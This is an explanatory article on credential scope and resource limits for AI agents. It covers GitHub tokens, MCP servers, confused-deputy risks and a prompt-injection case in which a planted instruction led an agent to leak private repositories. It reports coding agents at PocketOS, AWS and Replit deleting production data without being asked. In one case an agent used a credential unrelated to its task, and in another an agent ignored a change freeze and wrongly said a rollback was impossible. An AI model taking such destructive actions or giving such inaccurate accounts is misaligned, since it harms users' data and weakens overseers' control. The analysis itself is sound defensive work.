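# Credential scope and resource limits for AI agents: why fixes after an incident often fail and what to set when a tool is connected

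## What decides how much damage an agent can do?

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent as a language model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. The model runs inside a program that offers it tools, which are operations such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or editing a file. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool and supplies its inputs, the program makes the call and returns the result, and the model picks the next step.

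Most useful tools act on another system, which requires a credential (a token, key, password or role) to prove that the request has permission. Every credential has a scope, meaning the operations it permits and the resources (files, tables, repositories, servers) it permits them on. The natural time to choose the scope is integration time, when a team is connecting a tool and nothing yet depends on its credential. But a developer in a hurry may paste in a key that already works for everything, and the agent can then do anything the key permits, regardless of the job the developer had in mind.

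Security engineers use the term blast radius for the damage an agent could do if it errs or someone manipulates it. The blast radius depends on what the agent can reach and on any enforced limits on how much it may do there. A better model may go wrong less often, but the worst case stays about as bad because it depends on permissions.

### One request, from the model to the resource

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository on GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. The assistant connects through the GitHub MCP server, a program that turns an agent's tool calls into requests to GitHub. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for how agents find and call tools.

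1. The model writes a call to a tool named `list_issues`, with the repository's owner and name as inputs.
2. The application around the model receives the call. It may ask the user to approve, block certain tools, or log the call for a monitor. These checks, together with the instructions in the model's prompt, are application controls.
3. The tool server turns the call into a web request and attaches the credential, here a personal access token that the user created earlier.
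4. GitHub checks the token and performs or refuses the operation. This is resource-side enforcement: the system that receives the request makes the check, whatever program sent it.
5. The result returns as text and joins the model's context, where it can influence the next call.

When GitHub checks a request, it limits the token to what its owner can do, as GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains, and the token's own scopes or permissions restrict it further. Developers can see part of this check in the response, which lists the scopes the token has and the scopes the operation accepts, according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*.

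The reason for a request doesn't affect the check, because the prompt, the user's wishes and the agent's purpose stay in the application. If the model misreads its task and sends GitHub a request to delete a file, it looks the same to GitHub as a request the user wanted.

### Effective authority

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the set of operation–resource pairs that it can cause the surrounding systems to perform, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. For example, reading the issues of repository A is one pair, and deleting a file in repository B is another.

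P(*c*) is the set of pairs that the receiving system will accept from a credential *c*. An agent that can reach several credentials has an effective authority of at least the union P(*c*₁) ∪ P(*c*₂) ∪ … ∪ P(*c*ₙ). Teams tend to misjudge which credentials an agent can reach. These include the token that somebody configured for the agent, but also a database password in a file that the agent's shell tool can open, even if nobody remembers that the file exists.

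An application can add a filter that allows only some set F of operations. This reduces what the credential contributes to the agent's authority from P(*c*) to P(*c*) ∩ F, but only if every use of *c* must pass through the filter. If even one route bypasses it, the credential still contributes all of P(*c*).

GitHub's documentation for its MCP server (2026) describes a read-only mode in which the server offers no tools that can modify anything. This mode doesn't change the token. It works for an agent that can reach GitHub only through that server. But the same documentation suggests keeping the token in an environment variable or a small text file on the user's machine, where many coding agents also have a shell. An agent whose shell can read that file can send the token straight to GitHub with one command, and GitHub will accept a write.

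The list of tools that an agent sees is therefore a poor guide to its authority. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that the server now hides tools that a classic token, which is older and coarser, has no scope to use. With the newer fine-grained tokens, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's API rejects any call the token doesn't permit. An agent with a narrow token may therefore see a tool for pushing files that fails every time. Another agent may see only a few tools that look harmless but hold a token that can rewrite every repository its owner has.

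*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Parkinson and colleagues need a version of it for their scheme, in which a separate service issues an agent's permissions. They assume that every route by which the agent can act passes through that service, and they call this the most demanding of their four assumptions. That assumption fails when credentials are embedded in tools or tool servers keep tokens after use.

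### Authority borrowed from other programs

An agent can also trigger operations it has no credential for, by making a request to a program that does. *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy's 1988 paper, gives the classic account, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to mark which one a given write relied on.

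A tool server with its own powerful credential can play the same role as the compiler, with the agent as the user. One of the GitHub server's optional tools starts an automated workflow and needs only the same general scope as reading an issue. If that workflow deploys software, the agent's effective authority includes deploying software, even though its token gives it no permission on any production server.

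The agent can also be the deputy, since it acts with the user's credential while reading text that strangers wrote. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) proposes treating language models as an "inherently confusable deputy", on the grounds that the technology draws no inherent line between instructions and data. Hardy could hope to redesign the compiler to keep its two authorities apart, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably inside a model.

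### The GitHub token, counted

In Parkinson and colleagues' example of the issue summary, the task needs two read-only tools on one repository. A classic token with the `repo` scope gives the agent far more than that. It opens up roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository that the user can reach. In the server's June 2026 documentation, six of the write tools create or change repositories, branches and files, seven act on pull requests (proposed code changes, which one of the tools can merge), and three act on issues.

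The gap is wider when counted in pairs of one tool and one repository. A later simulation by the same researchers assumes a user with 50 repositories. The task needs 2 pairs, while the token allows about 2,000, of which about 800 are writes. This count is rough because a few tools, such as user search, do not act on a particular repository, and the user may lack write access to some of the 50. Correcting for these would still leave far more than 2 pairs.

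Even the figure of 40 covers only the server's default tools. According to GitHub's page on scopes, `repo` also allows managing a repository's collaborators and webhooks (automatic messages to outside addresses), as well as organisations' team memberships. None of the default tools can add a collaborator, but the token permits it if the user has the right to do so. Deleting a whole repository requires a separate scope, so an agent with this token could delete files throughout a repository but not the repository itself.

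For private repositories, a user cannot fix this by choosing a smaller classic scope, because the tools for listing and reading issues require `repo`, as do the tools for pushing files and merging pull requests. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* states that no scope currently limits source code access to read-only. With a fine-grained token, the user can select one repository and grant only permission to read issues, although every such token can also read all public repositories on GitHub. That is close to what the task needs, but if the user next asks the agent to fix a failing build, the agent will also need permission to write code.

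The classic token violates the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. Four decades later, Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) still included the original page for security students at the University of California San Diego.

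### Error, manipulation and theft

An agent's credential can do harm in three quite different ways, and the defences differ in which of them they touch.

An agent can do damage by mistake, without an attacker, as when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. Agents also use permissions they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which 6 of the agents picked a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

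An outsider may also manipulate the agent by planting instructions in text it will read, which is called prompt injection. In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security firm Invariant Labs reported a case that matches the GitHub example. A malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The user's token permitted every step. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, a token with read access to only the public repository would have prevented the attack. It would have done so even if the model had tried to follow the instruction.

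That matters because models sometimes follow such instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues compare a model acting as a guard to an access check that refuses 99% of forbidden requests. An attacker needs only the remaining 1%. They also identify the security principles that systems violated in 11 real attacks on agents. They list least privilege among the principles violated in the theft of data through Microsoft Copilot, an attack on the code editor Cursor and leaks of secrets from the coding agent Devin.

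A thief who copies the token from a file or a log can send requests from another machine without involving the agent. GitHub's guidance compares personal access tokens to passwords. On the command line, the token alone identifies the user, because GitHub does not use the username that Git asks for to authenticate. The thief's requests skip the model, the application and the tool server, which are three of the five steps in the request's path. They also bypass the prompt, the approval step, the read-only mode and any monitor that watches the agent.

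Scope limits the damage in all of these cases because no request can bypass GitHub's check. The limit differs between an agent and a thief, though. An agent that makes a mistake or is manipulated can do anything within its effective authority, including what it can get other services to do. A thief starts with only the stolen credential, but can also use any other credentials it gives access to.

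A credential's scope determines which operations an agent may perform on which resources, but not how many times. A token that can write to only one repository can still ruin that repository unless something also caps the number or rate of permitted actions. Read-only access can also cause harm, since a disclosure can take seconds and nobody can undo it. Parkinson and colleagues stress that the danger in the Invariant Labs case came from one agent having access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. If an agent reads strangers' text and holds both a credential that reads private code and another that posts public comments, it can leak the code. A review that takes credentials one at a time will miss this, because each may seem low-risk on its own.

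## What happened in the recorded incidents, and what did the fixes change?

Three incidents have public accounts detailed enough to compare the agent's permissions with the later fixes: PocketOS in April 2026, Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 and the coding platform Replit in July 2025. In each case, according to at least one side, a coding agent deleted something in production, the live system customers use. None of the accounts mentions an attacker.

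### PocketOS and the token for domain names

PocketOS sells reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software to car rental firms and similar businesses, and it kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, the editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Most public information about the incident comes from founder Jer Crane's post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published on X about 30 hours after the deletion. The post places the event on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, though some pages give a later date.

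According to Crane, the agent hit a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line program could add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. The agent used it to send Railway's API a single request containing the operation name `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups that Railway showed for it were gone.

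Railway's resource-side check allowed the request because the token was valid and covered the operation. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API treated the request exactly as it would one from a deployment script.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain an action will write something plausible whether or not it is true. The reply is more useful for the rule it quotes, which forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. The rule was clearly meant to prevent unrequested destructive actions, but it covered only git, which manages versions of code, and so did not apply to deleting a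 volume.

The next morning, a Saturday, people were arriving at rental counters that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had replied to Crane on X: "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how a model behaves. Abdelwahab describes such tests for the assistant built into Railway's dashboard, but Cursor sent its request directly to the API, not through that assistant.

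Crane announced on 27 April that the data had been recovered, and Abdelwahab confirmed that the customer has everything again (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). The two sides describe the backups differently. Crane cites a line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The post doesn't identify which copy Railway used. Crane could see no backup less than three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had not said whether it could recover the more recent data.

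### Could PocketOS have used a narrower token?

Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that the one involved had the widest access Railway offers. Abdelwahab concedes, though, that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

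Railway's *Public API* documentation, as of December 2026, describes three static tokens. An account token can do anything its owner can do, in every workspace the owner belongs to. A workspace token can reach everything in one workspace, the shared area where a team keeps its projects. A project token works only in one environment of one project, such as staging. The documentation also describes OAuth, a sign-in method that lets a user grant specific permissions to an outside application. Abdelwahab's list from April has the same four options, so the narrower tokens already existed when Crane's agent made its call.

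Crane is therefore wrong about environments and resources but right about operations, at least for static tokens. None of the three lets its creator allow changes to domains while forbidding the deletion of volumes.

Even the narrowest static token that suited Crane's task would probably have let the agent delete the same database, which matters for Abdelwahab's claim that the right scope existed. Crane needed the token to manage the domains of PocketOS's services, presumably the live ones. That required a project token for the production environment, and nothing in Railway's documentation excludes volume deletion from such a token. A staging token would have blocked the request, but it couldn't have managed production domains. The production token would still have protected the company's other projects and environments.

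An API like Railway's could limit tokens by operation. It uses GraphQL, a query language that separates reading data from changing it. Buildkite, a service that automates software builds, lets users create GraphQL tokens that can run queries, while the server rejects every change (*Read-only mode for GraphQL API tokens*). Crane needed to add a domain, which is a change, so a read-only token would not have been enough. PocketOS needed finer control, closer to the per-operation permissions of GitHub's fine-grained tokens.

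The token creation flow also had a misleading option, and the December documentation still describes one. A user who wants a token for an account or a workspace picks from a list of workspaces. Picking "No workspace" creates the account token, which is the most powerful kind. A user in a hurry could easily mistake that label for the most limited option.

### What Railway changed

Abdelwahab's post appeared within days. The main change it announced was a 48-hour delay before API deletions become permanent, which engineers call a soft delete. Until then, the API's `volumeDelete` had taken effect at once, while a volume deleted in Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

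This is a real improvement on the resource side, and it covers deletion requests from agents, scripts and thieves. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, so with an undo window the incident might have been a short outage instead of a lost weekend. Abdelwahab writes that the issue can't happen again. That seems right for the permanent loss of a volume through one API call, provided somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours.

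The token can still order the deletion, though, and the delay doesn't limit what else the token can do. Railway's documentation gives example requests for managing variables, which often hold passwords for other services, and for resetting database passwords. An account token can make these changes wherever its owner can. A soft delete for volumes can't undo the leak of a secret. Railway's request limits, up to 10,000 an hour on its Pro plan, don't help either when one request is enough to do the damage.

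Abdelwahab also recommends that customers use Railway's MCP server, which Railway was promoting the day before the deletion. Users sign in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and the server issues short-lived credentials, so no token has to be stored on disk. Because the server offers only a fixed set of tools, Abdelwahab says, an agent cannot "go rogue". But like GitHub's read-only mode, the server can't limit what an agent does through other routes, and the PocketOS agent had a command line and a token in a file.

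Abdelwahab promised to revisit the token creation flow so that users can see how much access each token gives. More than seven months later, the documentation clearly explains the token types and suggests a use for each, but users can still limit a static token only by account, workspace or environment, not by operation.

Railway has since introduced access groups, which let administrators on its larger contracts decide which people can open which projects (*Changelog #0303*, August 2026). The announcement doesn't present them as a response to PocketOS, and they would have done little there because they apply to people. According to Railway's *Access groups*, a workspace token acts as the workspace itself and belongs to no group, so it reaches every project even when access groups are on. Railway advises customers to treat such a token as equivalent to administrator access.

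The effect of access groups on account tokens is less clear. Railway says that access groups govern whatever a person signs in to, including the API, and an account token carries its owner's permissions, so if an ordinary member loses access to a project, that member's account token should lose it too. But administrators keep access to every project, and a founder who creates a company's tokens is very likely to be an administrator.

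In November, Railway added a page where administrators can see every workspace token, with its creator and date, and revoke it (*Changelog #0315*, 2026). Previously, only a token's creator could see or revoke it. The page makes forgotten workspace tokens easier to find, but each token keeps the same permissions until someone revokes it. The PocketOS token was an account token, which the page doesn't list.

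Tokens from April no longer work, but for an unrelated reason. Railway invalidated every user session and token on 21 October 2026 after an outside attack (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). Customers who still needed static tokens had to create new ones from the same menu.

### Amazon's disputed outage

The facts are harder to establish for an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system used by AWS customers had been down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its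 AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them, with the same permissions. The engineers had not needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

Amazon disputes much of this. In a public statement, it blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, that the event was brief, but the quoted reply gives no duration to compare with the 13 hours. Amazon also calls "entirely false" the newspaper's claim that a second event, reportedly involving another of its coding tools, affected AWS.

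Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted a production environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Amazon told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved. It also said that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action. The published statements leave open whether the engineer had changed that setting or approved the deletion.

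The two accounts agree about permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper's sources say that the agent had the same permissions as the engineer. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have caused the same outage. That is a fair defence of Kiro, and it also means that the role was what needed fixing.

Amazon says it put "numerous safeguards" in place and names one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder also reports staff training. The other safeguards are not public, so people outside Amazon can't tell whether it narrowed the role.

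Even the peer review could mean different things. AWS might refuse to issue the production role until a colleague approves, which would control when an engineer or an agent holds the credential. Or the review might be a procedure engineers must follow while the role works as before. Either way, the role's scope still determines what an agent can do after the approval.

The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile the new safeguards with Amazon's claim of mere user error. That seems a little unfair, since companies add checks after human mistakes too. A stronger complaint is that Amazon attributes the outage to one misconfigured role but doesn't say what happened to that role.

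### Replit and the shared database

Replit is a platform where people build and publish apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was nine days into building an app there when the agent deleted the app's production database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

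The freeze existed only as text, and SaaStr says that Replit's design offered no way to enforce one. A more basic problem, which the team hadn't suspected, was that the app had a single database for both development and live data. An agent that builds an app has to create and delete tables as it goes. On Replit at the time, the connection that let it do this with test data also let it do so with the customer's real records.

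The first reports of permanent loss were wrong, as they were at PocketOS. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Fortune reported that he then recovered the data by hand.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X within days that the company had begun rolling out "automatic DB dev/prod separation to prevent this categorically" (quoted in The Stack). The separation was then still in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Masad also pointed to backups that could restore a whole project with one click, and announced a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without putting their code at risk.

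By December 2026, Replit separated development and production databases by default. Each published app has its own production database, which Replit's documentation says the agent cannot modify. The agent's sessions connect automatically to the development database, and the agent reads live data through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes. If Lemkin's agent ran the same destructive commands with this setup, it would damage test data instead of production data. Lemkin wouldn't have to choose a token type or write a rule to get that protection.

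The agent can still affect live data in a few ways. If it changes the structure of the development database, such as by removing a column, Replit makes the same change in production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy and waits for approval. This safeguard depends on the user reading carefully, because a renamed column loses its contents if the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename.

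The agent's own connection can't reach the production database, but the published app has a separate connection that can, and the agent writes the app's code. If that code contains a faulty delete command and the user publishes it, the app will run the command on live data. As with Hardy's compiler, the problem is borrowed authority, because the agent's code runs with access that the agent itself doesn't have.

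The protection also covers only databases that Replit manages. Some apps use an outside database, and the user stores its connection string (an address that includes the password) among the project's secrets. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can check those secrets, so a connection string with write access could let it change the outside database. With some older apps, copying the app also copied its database connection, which left both apps and their published versions on one database. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's data disappeared.

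### The fixes side by side

Of the three companies, only Replit has publicly documented a change that took away the agent's permission to repeat the damaging action directly.

| Case | Credential | Rule in force | Action | Fix | Layer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway account token, created for managing domains | Written rule against destructive git commands | One API call deleted a production volume | 48-hour delay before deletions through the API become final; delayed deletion of backups | Resource side: deletion became recoverable. Static tokens still have no limit by operation |
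| AWS, December 2025 (disputed) | An engineer's role, with "broader permissions than expected" | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | Kiro reportedly deleted an environment in order to recreate it | Peer review for production access, staff training, other safeguards that Amazon does not name | Approval. Any change to the role is not public |
| Replit, July 2025 | One database connection for both development and live data | A freeze and eleven written warnings | The agent deleted the production database | Separate databases, with read-only access to production for the agent; easier restore; planning mode | Scope of the agent's connection, plus recovery and application controls |

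If an agent makes the same mistake again after the fixes, a Railway customer has to notice the deletion and undo it within two days, while a Replit customer has to repair a test database.

### What three cases cannot show

These incidents don't show how often agents with broad credentials cause damage. Crane and Lemkin described their own incidents on X, and employees anonymously told the press about the Amazon outage. If a company loses a database, restores it and tells no one, the incident isn't recorded.

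Public lists of incidents can't give a rate either, because that would require knowing how many agents were running with comparable access, and for how long. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists PocketOS as incident 1469, based on three reports, but its numbering covers AI incidents of every kind.

Several reports of one event may also go back to a single witness. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* is mostly quotations from Crane's post. Details also change as they are copied. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a 27 April entry in the organisation's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that describes a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time that had passed since the deletion, with the recent data still missing.

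The cases can't measure how much narrow credentials help, either, because when a narrow token stops an agent from deleting a database, the result is an error message that doesn't make the news. They also don't settle whether agents make such mistakes more often than people do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the reported statements include no figures.

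The sample also leans towards data loss, because people notice a missing database within minutes but may never discover that one was copied. TechTarget describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious prompt ended up inside Amazon's Q extension for a popular code editor. AWS traced it to "an inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the project's build settings. The token's broad scope let an outsider tamper with the tool itself, which neither a soft delete nor a separate production database would have prevented.

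## Why are tools connected with broad credentials in the first place?

In all three incidents, the agent did the damage with a permission that was already in place, and no public account describes anyone deciding that the agent should have it. Crane had wanted to manage domain names, and Lemkin's team didn't know that test and live data shared a database. Excess access often builds up like this, through small decisions that seem reasonable to someone trying to get a tool working.

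### Missing permissions cause errors, excess ones don't

If an agent's credential lacks a permission, the tool call fails and somebody has to fix it. Extra permissions cause no errors, so a developer who keeps adding access until the errors stop will get a working tool without any sign that the credential is too broad.

People who run ordinary servers have the same problem. Users report being denied access but rarely complain of having too much, according to Shen, Shan and Zhou in *Multiview* (2023). Their paper starts from *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), a study of real cases from forums and mailing lists. In 38.1% of those cases, the administrator resolved the error by granting too much access. Many had changed settings until the error went away. People who ask for help on forums probably have harder problems than most, so the rate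 across all such fixes may be lower.

Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 11 professionals and 9 graduate students each worked on five access problems adapted from real ones. A security expert judged 22 of 50 fixes insecure when participants worked without help, compared with 1 of 50 when they had a report from the researchers' diagnostic tool. In one problem, a student volunteer couldn't open the current year's admissions applications, and several participants solved it by adding the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, which could also read financial records. In another, three participants copied forum commands that opened the directories to every user on the machine.

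Poor error messages explain part of this. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, may report that it denied permission for a table without identifying the role that lacked access or which of 12 kinds of privilege it needed. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) describes a second experiment, in which 32 administrators worked on six real access problems. They made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with messages that included the missing details.

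Both experiments were small, tested the researchers' own tools, and had participants repair servers rather than connect agents. But the differences are too large for carelessness to explain. Many people grant too much access because they can't see which permission is missing.

### Nobody can list the agent's operations in advance

A good error message helps only after something has failed, so a developer connecting a tool has to guess which permissions it needs. AWS's *Least Privilege Review* says, without giving figures, that developers are often unsure what a role needs and ask for extra permissions in the rush to deploy.

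A developer can read an ordinary program's code and list the calls it makes, but an agent chooses its calls as it runs. Parkinson and colleagues argue that the access an agent needs depends on the task and can change partway through, when the agent discovers a new subgoal. A credential that covers every task the agent might get will therefore usually grant more access than any one task needs.

In July 2026 Microsoft described how an agent's access grows when its job changes. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Instead of rethinking the role, the team grants broader access than it intended. Microsoft calls the pattern common but doesn't say how often it has seen it.

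The initial choice of scope matters more than it seems to at the time. Suppose the Reader role covers 200 servers. Because the role can't change anything, the team has little reason to ask whether the agent needs access to all of them. If the team later replaces Reader with a role that can write to the same servers, the agent can change all 200, even though it may have needed to repair only one.

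Tool servers can accumulate unneeded scopes in the same way. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that servers request more scopes as they gain features, but nobody removes the old scopes when a feature is dropped. This too is an observation, and the paper does not count how often it happens.

### The platform may have nothing smaller

Sometimes a developer knows exactly what access a tool needs but can't request it because the platform offers only broader permissions. Railway's static tokens had this problem, as did GitHub's `repo` scope. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) examined Travis CI and CircleCI, two outside services that build and test customers' code. Both services asked for read-only access to code hosted on GitLab or Bitbucket, but on GitHub they could request only the `repo` scope, which includes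 write access. The services did the same job on all three platforms, so the difference came from the permissions each platform offered.

A platform can also offer fine-grained permissions but apply them to too large a unit of work. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, permissions apply to a whole job rather than to its individual steps, so a step may hold a permission that only another step needs (*Granite*, 2025). An agent that keeps one credential for a whole session has a similar problem. If it needs write access for its last action, it also has that access while it reads text from strangers at the start.

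### Most people keep the default

The best-known figure on excess permissions also comes from Koishybayev and colleagues, who reported that 99.8% of 447,238 GitHub workflows from 213,854 public repositories were over-privileged. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test each proposed change.

At the time, a workflow could read and write its repository's code unless its author added a `permissions` field. Only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, had that field, so the other 99.8% had read and write access by default. Of those 900, only 62% set access to read-only.

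The figure therefore shows how many people left a default alone. It doesn't show that 99.8% of workflows had access they didn't need, because the researchers didn't check what each one did. Their sample even leaned towards workflows that write, since they found repositories through activity from the bot account GitHub uses when a workflow acts on a repository. The activity dates from 2019 to July 2021, so the figure is a poor guide to GitHub today.

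Later studies found more workflow authors setting permissions, though still a minority. *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2022) checked 131,168 workflows from the software supply chains of 50 projects and found that 62% declared no permissions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows in its sample declared none. The samples differ too much to show a trend. A workflow that declares no permissions gets the default ones, which may be broader than it needs.

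Cloud customers seem to treat default keys the same way. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), updated in November, draws on data from thousands of its customers. This is vendor data, as Datadog sells cloud security monitoring. Microsoft's Azure creates AI resources with long-lived keys already generated, and 97% of the Azure organisations in the data leave that default unchanged. By contrast, long-lived keys are used by nearly half of the organisations on Google's Gemini and only 17% of those on Amazon's Bedrock.

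The three percentages aren't quite comparable, because the Azure one counts organisations where the keys exist, even if nobody uses them. The keys also give access to AI models rather than a company's databases or code, and the finding is about how long they last, not how much they permit. The finding is good evidence that people keep the credential a platform creates for them, but it can't be used to estimate how many agents have too much access.

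Data on agents' own tools have a similar gap. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a credential, 29% relied on static tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. These figures don't compare an agent's permissions with what its work requires. A server without authentication may be harmless if it only looks up public information, though the study found one that exposed sensitive data. OAuth can grant a broad scope as easily as a narrow one.

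### The agent borrows its user's login

The quickest working credential to find is often the developer's own. A coding agent on a laptop may run under the developer's account, with access to the same files and command-line logins. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the host machine.

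A person's account has to allow everything that person does over months or years, so an agent that uses it for ten minutes gets far more access than it needs. Even the people who normally use these accounts leave most of their access unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Microsoft, also a vendor, which found that identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions.

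Excess permissions may persist because most of their holders never use them. But while an engineer may never learn that an account can delete a database, an agent trying to get past an error may find and use that permission within seconds.

Letting an agent use its user's login is sometimes the right choice. An email assistant that acts as its user can read only that user's mail, while one with its own account might have access to the whole company's. But Microsoft says teams consistently fail to decide whether an agent acts as itself, as its user or as some mix of the two. When this is left undecided, the logs may show which tool ran during an incident but not who authorised it.

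### The prototype goes into production

Early tests often use an administrator's credential so that permissions can't get in the way. Once the tool works, people begin to rely on it. Microsoft says the fastest way to create long-term risk is to grant an Owner or Admin role to unblock a pilot and never revisit it. Nothing prompts the team to revisit the role, because excess permissions cause no errors. Microsoft adds that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

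The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in late May and early June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 46% of the developers surveyed run agents in production, and 40% give agents persistent access to systems and secrets that remains after the task ends. About a quarter write credentials directly into scripts or configuration files, which are easy to copy from a prototype into a live system.

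This is vendor data too. 1Password is building a credential broker, a service that controls how agents get and use credentials, so it gains if companies worry about such habits. The survey also measures how long access lasts rather than how broad it is, so it would count persistent read access to one folder but not an administrator token that expires in an hour.

When asked more directly, 33% of the developers who use agents said their company had suffered a breach or incident tied to over-privileged non-human identities. Those identities also include the accounts of ordinary scripts and services, so agents didn't necessarily cause the incidents.

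Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, told Help Net Security that companies usually deploy first, try to add governance afterwards, and write a real policy only after an incident. He doubts that more training would help and thinks the secure option has to become the easy one. Meller has a commercial interest in this view, but the experiments with administrators are consistent with it, since participants made far fewer insecure fixes when they had better information.

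### The case for starting broad

Some of the advice to start with broad permissions comes from AWS, a cloud provider. Its guide to managing permissions, *Security best practices in IAM*, tells customers to grant only what a task requires, but adds that they might start broad while they explore what they need, and reduce permissions as the use case matures. A blog post, *Least Privilege in Practice* (2022), quotes this advice and recommends starting as an administrator. It argues that building up from zero wastes time because permission errors often give too little information to act on.

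Starting an experiment with a broad credential can make sense. A program often stops at the first permission it lacks, so finding all the permissions for a task that needs eight can take eight failed runs. With a broad credential, one run can finish, and the log will list all eight. The experiment may also be abandoned within a week, which would waste any time spent on scoping the credential carefully. And if the agent wrecks an empty test database, someone can create another.

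An agent may also keep trying after a system refuses it access. If it can reach a broader credential, as an agent could at PocketOS, a narrow credential still interrupts its work but provides little protection.

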